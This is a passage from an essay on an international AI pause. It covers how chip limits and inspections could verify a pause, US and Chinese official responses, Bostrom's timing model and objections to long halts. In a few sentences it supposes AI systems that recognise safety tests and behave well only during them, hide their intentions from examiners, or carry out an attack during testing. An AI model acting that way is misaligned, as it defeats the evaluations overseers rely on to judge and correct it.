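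The owner would also have to connect those chips without anyone noticing. A single building with 15,000 chips uses a lot of electricity, which could give it away. Spreading the chips over 150 sites would make them harder to find but would slow the communication that training depends on. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore includes research on distributed training, which spreads one training run across many places, among the work governments would have to restrict.

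Under a hardwired pause, inspection would become easier in some ways over time, because a cheat would have no new training-capable chips to replace those that wore out. An unregistered stockpile would be most dangerous in the middle of the pause, when methods had improved but many of the old chips still worked. Under a breakout-time rule that allowed new training chips, factories would keep adding to the stock that inspectors had to track.

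*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China in which compute grows even while both sides comply. A country that starts cheating later can advance faster, which gives its rival less time to respond, so the breakout time shrinks as the pause continues. If efficiency tripled each year and the permitted number of chips stayed the same, a breakout time of three years would fall to 12 months after the first year and to four months after the second. Governments could restore it by cutting the permitted number of chips by two-thirds every year, or by banning more models.

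In principle, the breakout-time rule handles efficiency gains better than a fixed limit on training compute because it requires officials to respond to them. But officials would have to notice the gains, agree on their size and then take chips or models away from people who had done nothing wrong. The United States and China would probably disagree about each reduction.

#### Progress on chips that cannot train

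Inference-only chips would prevent one kind of cheating but not another. Engineers could still improve an approved model's results without changing its weights, and the chips would make this cheaper. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), even a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations can reach frontier-level results this way.

Wesley Holliday told Nautilus that recursive self-improvement through training new models wouldn't be feasible on such chips. This is a strong advantage, but AI agents could use the chips to invent better training methods. A secret project could try those methods, and companies could use them as soon as the pause ended. Like Scher and colleagues, *The Closing Window* would therefore extend monitoring to inference once models became dangerous enough, to detect prohibited work or confirm that the chips run only approved models.

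AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies, with read-only access to the companies' messages, code and records of computer use. The inspectors could probably detect violations of detailed rules, such as a ban on autonomous AI research, that counting chips would miss. They could not inspect a laboratory they didn't know about, and each government would have to trust its rival's inspectors with valuable information.

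Preparation would make all of these measures less disruptive. The AI Futures Project warns that if governments had to stop training before developing good verification tools, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while. It prefers modifying existing data centers so that they can only run finished models.

### What the two governments have said

Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins" (TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*). He also dismissed the risks and said that American law already forbids companies from creating dangerous technologies, according to the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). An agreement that bound China would address his fear of falling behind, but it would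 not satisfy his wish to win the race, because it would limit the United States too.

Beijing criticized the essay for different reasons. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. He objected to the hostile framing and to American attempts to hold China back, so we can't infer from his reply whether China would accept equal limits on both countries. Amodei's plan may make such limits harder to negotiate, because it combines an invitation to cooperate with stricter controls on chips.

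Later in September the two governments agreed to talk. After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for communicating about incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). Neither arrangement limits how fast either country may develop AI.

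The White House gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not specify which incidents would qualify or what information the governments would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo says he thinks an AI agent that broke into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. He adds that each government would first need its own rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, so that it would know what to warn the other about.

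US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the US-China AI dialogue was under way, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported on 11 November. He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel and expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Shared testing methods could eventually help inspectors judge whether a model was safe, but verifying a pause would require far more, including lists of chips and access to data centers.

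Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to keep developing AI. He still sees the talks as a way to build confidence and help each government understand the risks. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical means of verification, which they could do before either government decided it wanted a slowdown.

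Both governments are tightening controls on AI technology. On 16 October China proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to its list of controlled exports, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require licenses for the rest. Companies had to start registering such exports immediately, even though the list was only a draft. These records could help Beijing keep track of its AI industry, but a government that treats its models as strategic assets may be less willing to show them to foreign inspectors.

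## The costs of waiting and the risk of never resuming

Even if the United States and China could enforce a long halt, people would keep dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues against long delays on these grounds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. Refusing is also dangerous, and the best time to operate depends on how quickly surgeons are improving.

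Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, which he calls a person-affecting perspective. From an impersonal perspective, the interests of everyone who might live in the future would also count. He leaves that analysis for later work and warns that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### The break-even risk

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

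(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching raises expected quality-adjusted life when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If life after the launch were twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 98.6%.

This argument depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would fall to 33.3%. That is still very high, but most people don't try to maximize their expected years of life. Bostrom acknowledges that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. The choice between building superintelligence now and never building it is also artificial, since most advocates of a halt want it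 eventually.

### When waiting makes the launch safer

Bostrom's next model lets safety research lower the risk while people wait. The chance of catastrophe if the launch happens after t years is p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk of launching today. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, then r = −ln(1 − g). Expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

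The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The delay T that makes E(t) as large as possible is

T = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If this is zero or negative, people should launch immediately.

Under the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). That level is about 19% if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and about 3% if it removes half. The best delays below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

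| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

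Delays of ten years or more are best only when the starting risk is very high and safety research lowers it slowly. If research is fast, it removes most of the danger within a few years. If it achieves almost nothing, people usually do better to accept the risk and launch while they are still alive to benefit. The exception is when catastrophe is nearly certain, because existing people then have so little to gain from launching now that they should wait decades for even slow progress.

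#### Discounting

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as one now. Many people care less about benefits that are far in the future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year today. The table shows how the best delay changes with the discount rate. The last column also assumes that life after the launch is twice as good.

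| Starting risk and yearly progress | No discounting | 1.5% | 3% | 5% | 3%, better life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 2.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 3.8 years | None |
| 50%, falling by 1% | None | 3 years | 29 years | 56 years | None |

Discounting favors waiting because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries of life while leaving the danger of an early death nearly unchanged. Assuming that life will be better after the launch favors launching earlier, because impatient people want that better life sooner. These assumptions hardly matter when research is fast, but when it is slow they can change the answer from an immediate launch to a delay of half a century. The model therefore gives little guidance in the case where people disagree most.

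Bostrom also tries a version in which extra years of life count for less the more of them a person already has. Combined with 3% discounting and a better life after AI is launched, this raises the best delay from zero to 1.1 years when the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The launch would then have a 17.9% chance of killing everyone.

#### How many people die during a delay

Bostrom's model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It assumes a constant risk of death and an average of 40 remaining years of life, which together imply that 2.5% of people die every year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. Because most people die old, the death rate among people alive today starts much lower than 2.5% and rises as they age.

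With Carlsmith's figure of 0.75% in Bostrom's formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year grows from 8 months to about 11 years. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, because people alive today will be dying at a higher rate by then. If the risk instead falls by half each year, the best delay grows from 2.6 years to 4.4. Someone can therefore accept Bostrom's ethical standpoint and his figure of 1,400 years and still favor a delay of several years.

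People's interests also conflict in ways that an average doesn't show. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. A healthy 20-year-old could reasonably want to wait much longer than a dying person would. Bostrom points out that a government giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore prefer a shorter delay.

### A short pause at the end

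Bostrom expects safety research to progress rapidly once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test it directly and use its abilities in their work. He expects diminishing returns later. In his example, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% after that. At those rates, the risk falls by about 30% in the first 0.3 years and by nearly half within 1.3 years.

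In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until it arrives. The best pause between building the system and deploying it widely is then about 9 months if launching today would carry a 20% risk, 1.3 years if the risk is 50%, and 2.2 years if it is 80%. Many of his results are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points where he assumes research slows down. Because the lengths mostly follow from those assumptions, his general advice to pause while research is fastest deserves more confidence than the numbers.

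Bostrom also finds that speeding up the stage before the system is built is often worthwhile. With a 20% risk, people would do best to build the system immediately instead of in five years, and then pause for 1.3 years. They would still launch it 3.7 years earlier than if they had waited five years and not paused. He calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is close to the surgical pause Alexander described in 2023 and the opposite of a halt that starts now.

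The plan works only if developers can stop at the right moment. Bostrom notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead, so it could not pause for 1.3 years unless its rivals cooperated. His model also assumes that a catastrophe can happen only at launch. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and a far more capable system might do much more harm while researchers were still studying it. In that case, rushing to build it would remove some of the safety that the pause was meant to provide.

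In a further version, the launch date depends on the results of safety tests. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, with a slightly higher risk. In both, people do better on average than if they had fixed the launch date beforehand, which is a reason to end a restriction based on evidence rather than on a set date. But Bostrom assumes that riskier systems fail more tests, and a risky system could pass by recognizing the tests and behaving well during them.

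### Counting future generations

Carlsmith calls ignoring future people in this context "a morally glaring omission". Bostrom himself took the impersonal view in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", and reached a very different conclusion. He argued that a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. If civilization could flourish for a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would take away 1% of that time, the same expected loss as a one-point increase in the risk of extinction.

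The comparison holds only if waiting is safe. If catastrophes unrelated to AI have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, which is Carlsmith's figure, humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years. If superintelligence would end this background risk, cutting the danger from AI by one percentage point would justify a delay of about ten years, compared with about ten million years in the 2003 argument.

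Replacing life expectancy with humanity's chance of survival adapts Bostrom's newer model to this view. If b is the yearly background risk, the best delay becomes (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (b + r)/b]. The next table compares the two standpoints, assuming a starting risk of 20%, a background risk of 0.1% a year and no discounting.

| Share of the AI risk removed each year | People alive today, 2.5% dying each year | People alive today, 0.75% dying each year | Humanity's survival |
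|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | About 79 years |
| 10% | 8 months | About 11 years | About 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years | 7.1 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |

If research removes 90% of the risk each year, everyone should favor a delay of one to three years, whatever they think about future generations. If it removes only 1%, someone who counts only people alive today would launch the AI immediately, while someone concerned with humanity's survival would wait most of a century. Much of the dispute over whether to delay briefly or halt for decades combines a disagreement about ethics with one about how fast research can lower the risk.

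If the world were more dangerous, with a background risk of 1% a year, the 29-year wait in the table would fall to about 8 years. Carlsmith warns that more capable AI could raise this risk, but adds that weaker AI tools might lower it during a delay. The same tools could reduce deaths from disease. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-aging treatments developed without superintelligence could make much longer delays worthwhile.

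#### Objections to the 2003 argument

Matthew Barnett, the critic of long pauses, thinks the 2003 argument needs too many questionable assumptions. One is that settling two galaxies is twice as good as settling one. Others are that new people can replace those alive today without moral loss, that benefits deserve no extra weight for coming sooner, and that a civilization delayed by a million years would turn out just as valuable. Barnett finds the last assumption especially weak. If human values are so fragile that a small error in training an AI could destroy them, a million years of cultural and biological change might too.

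This is a good objection to a delay of a million years but a weak one to a delay of thirty, because people's values will change over thirty years with or without superintelligence.

A utilitarian might also doubt that human extinction from AI would end everything of value. Unlike an asteroid, AI systems that replaced humanity might build a civilization of their own. If they were conscious and lived well, an impartial observer might not regard the future as lost. Nobody knows whether they would be conscious or live well, so this possibility weakens the long-term argument for delay without refuting it, and it doesn't make extinction any less bad for the people who would die.

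### How a halt could become permanent

Barnett wrote in 2023 that an indefinite pause, which he defined as one that delays AI by more than ten years, would probably require a world government or something close to it. Any country that broke the agreement could become immensely rich. He compared the problem to tax havens, which survive repeated attempts to eliminate them because each one profits from attracting other countries' money. Countries that refused to join might have to be forced, perhaps by war.

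Surveillance would have to grow as training became cheaper. Barnett suggested, based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, that people might eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million when he wrote. The MIRI draft sets its ceiling at the same amount of computation. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, about a decade of ordinary progress could bring the price back down. Small teams can also develop better algorithms, and preventing that would mean policing what researchers tell one another. Barnett fears that the resulting distrust and corruption would outlast the pause, just as communist rule still affects how people vote in eastern Germany.

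Supporters of a halt answer that governments can control chips instead of people. Inspectors would watch a few factories and large data centers, and stopping production of training chips would block much of the hardware progress in Barnett's calculation. This argument is persuasive for the first years of a halt. But as better methods let hidden projects use fewer chips, governments would have to slow research too. Under the MIRI draft, they would already track thousands of researchers. That is far fewer people than the whole population, but the number could grow if the halt lasted for decades.

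#### Why nobody might lift it

Governments sometimes extend restrictions they introduced as temporary. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear plants for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close all of them. In the United States, building nuclear plants stayed legal, but capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements. Barnett also mentions restrictions that ended quickly, including the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Either outcome is possible, but his examples are too few and too different from AI for us to estimate how likely each one is.

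Bostrom describes how reasonable people might postpone a launch forever. Someone who has decided to swim may stand at the edge of cold water and keep choosing to wait another minute. Officials could likewise postpone superintelligence each time the launch date arrived. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting may suit them personally, and the same will be true of their successors. Competition would normally end such a delay, so Bostrom worries most about a single dominant power or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

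A permanent halt could leave humanity exposed to other disasters indefinitely. Barnett imagines a stable world government under which people come, over centuries, to see a lack of technological progress as natural, and some other catastrophe could eventually kill everyone. He doesn't consider this scenario especially plausible, and it would require governments to enforce a ban for far longer than any modern arms treaty has lasted.

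The usual safeguard is to state in the agreement what would end the halt. This gives people who want to resume something definite to work toward, but it fails if the condition is impossible to meet. Barnett thinks that if companies had to prove a system safe, they might fail for decades or even centuries, because an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. Carlsmith adds that governments are less likely to adopt a plan that doesn't explain how developers could win approval to continue. An attainable standard would have to allow some risk, and advocates who consider any risk of extinction unacceptable would find that hard to support.

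#### Reversible bans and irreversible disasters

Supporters of a halt also point out that governments can repeal a mistaken ban but cannot undo extinction. This is a strong reason to prefer too much caution to too little, at least for a while. But some of the ban's harms would also be irreversible. At today's rate, more than 600 million people would die in ten years, and a safe superintelligence might have saved many of them. A world government powerful enough to maintain the ban for generations might also be very hard to remove.

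Barnett agrees that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, and he would accept a police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the arguments for expecting a catastrophe were too abstract and had little support from the behavior of real systems. The attack on Hugging Face provides some of the evidence he found missing, though it falls far short of showing that extinction is near.

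Some critics of Barnett reply that governments would give up a pause long before they built a police state to preserve it. If they are right, people should worry less about tyranny and more about what happens when a pause collapses.

### If a halt collapses

Carlsmith doubts that a strict halt would last decades, because many countries might be able to develop AI, a new leader could withdraw from the agreement, and research on algorithms is hard to restrict. Bostrom adds that if enforcement is weak, development may continue only in secret programs or in the least cooperative countries. A national ban that exempted the military could also move the work into secret projects with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research.

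If an agreement failed after many years, companies could use all the chips and methods that had accumulated. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates this danger for AI 2040, a plan to delay superintelligence. Under that plan, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster, and a year's progress might take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster, and a year's progress might take about a day.

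Unused algorithms would also accumulate, because the plan's international consortium would forbid companies from using published methods it considered too dangerous. According to Forethought, a country that broke the agreement could adopt all the banned methods almost immediately and gain a large advantage.

The estimate for 2040 is very speculative. It assumes that the fivefold gain recurs with each of four tenfold increases in computing power, although some experiments would still take days or weeks however many chips a company had. But even a tenth of the estimated acceleration would leave governments only a few days to respond to developments that would otherwise have taken a year.

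If Plan A collapsed, AI progress could be faster than after the collapse of a full halt, because a halt that stopped chip production would leave far less computing power for a restart. The AI Futures Project responds that researchers would by then have spent years studying expert-level AI, and that the two countries would destroy their exposed data centers. Whether Plan A is safer therefore depends on how much alignment research achieves before the collapse and on whether governments would actually destroy the data centers.

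### What a short delay could waste

Bostrom thinks a company that uses up its lead taking extra precautions is less likely to cause these problems. This kind of pause needs no new enforcement agency and ends by itself when a rival catches up. A short delay under a law or treaty is also easier to reverse than a halt with no end date. The main weakness of a short delay is that it may end with the problem unsolved.

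A two-year delay would cut a starting risk of 20% to 5% if research removed half of the remaining risk each year. If research removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, the delay would cut it to about 16%, and if research removed 1%, to about 19.6%. In the last two cases, people would face nearly the same decision as before, possibly with a larger stock of chips and a smaller lead over their rivals.

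#### Political will

A delay that comes too early might reduce public support for a later one. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raises the concern that people will see no benefit from a pause, conclude that it was pointless, and refuse another when it would be more useful. Even an unsuccessful call for a pause could discredit those who warned of danger if no disaster followed.

The 2023 letter is a small test of this second worry. Companies ignored it and no catastrophe happened, but three years later the heads of several leading companies endorsed slowing down, so the letter evidently didn't make such a request impossible. The effect of an actual pause is harder to predict. It would impose costs on investors, workers and customers, who might organize against the next one, but it could also give inspectors and officials experience that would make a later restriction easier to enforce.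 Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference.

#### False reassurance

The public might also believe that a delay had made AI safe when only time had passed. Bostrom warns of rules that add paperwork and slow useful products while doing nothing about the serious risks. The announced length of a delay can mislead people too, since a six-week postponement like Anthropic's may gain only a few days.

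Governments could reduce this problem by having independent auditors publish the estimated delay and the results of safety tests. The auditors would also need to say which dangers the tests could not detect. If a system then failed a test at the end of a delay, people outside the company would know and could cite the failure as a reason to extend the delay.

#### Extending the delay

Supporters of a short delay can reply that if the evidence is still bad after two years, governments can add another year, and they will know more by then. Germany's nuclear suspension shows that a three-month restriction can turn into a much longer one. Barnett uses the same case as a warning, since repeated extensions could produce an indefinite pause that nobody had voted for at the start.

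Extending a delay is realistic only if the parties can wait longer without falling behind. A company or country that has delayed alone may have no lead left. An agreement between the United States and China would avoid this problem, but either government could refuse to renew it. The two governments would probably find it easier to agree on the terms of an extension at the start, before either knew which of them the delay would favor.
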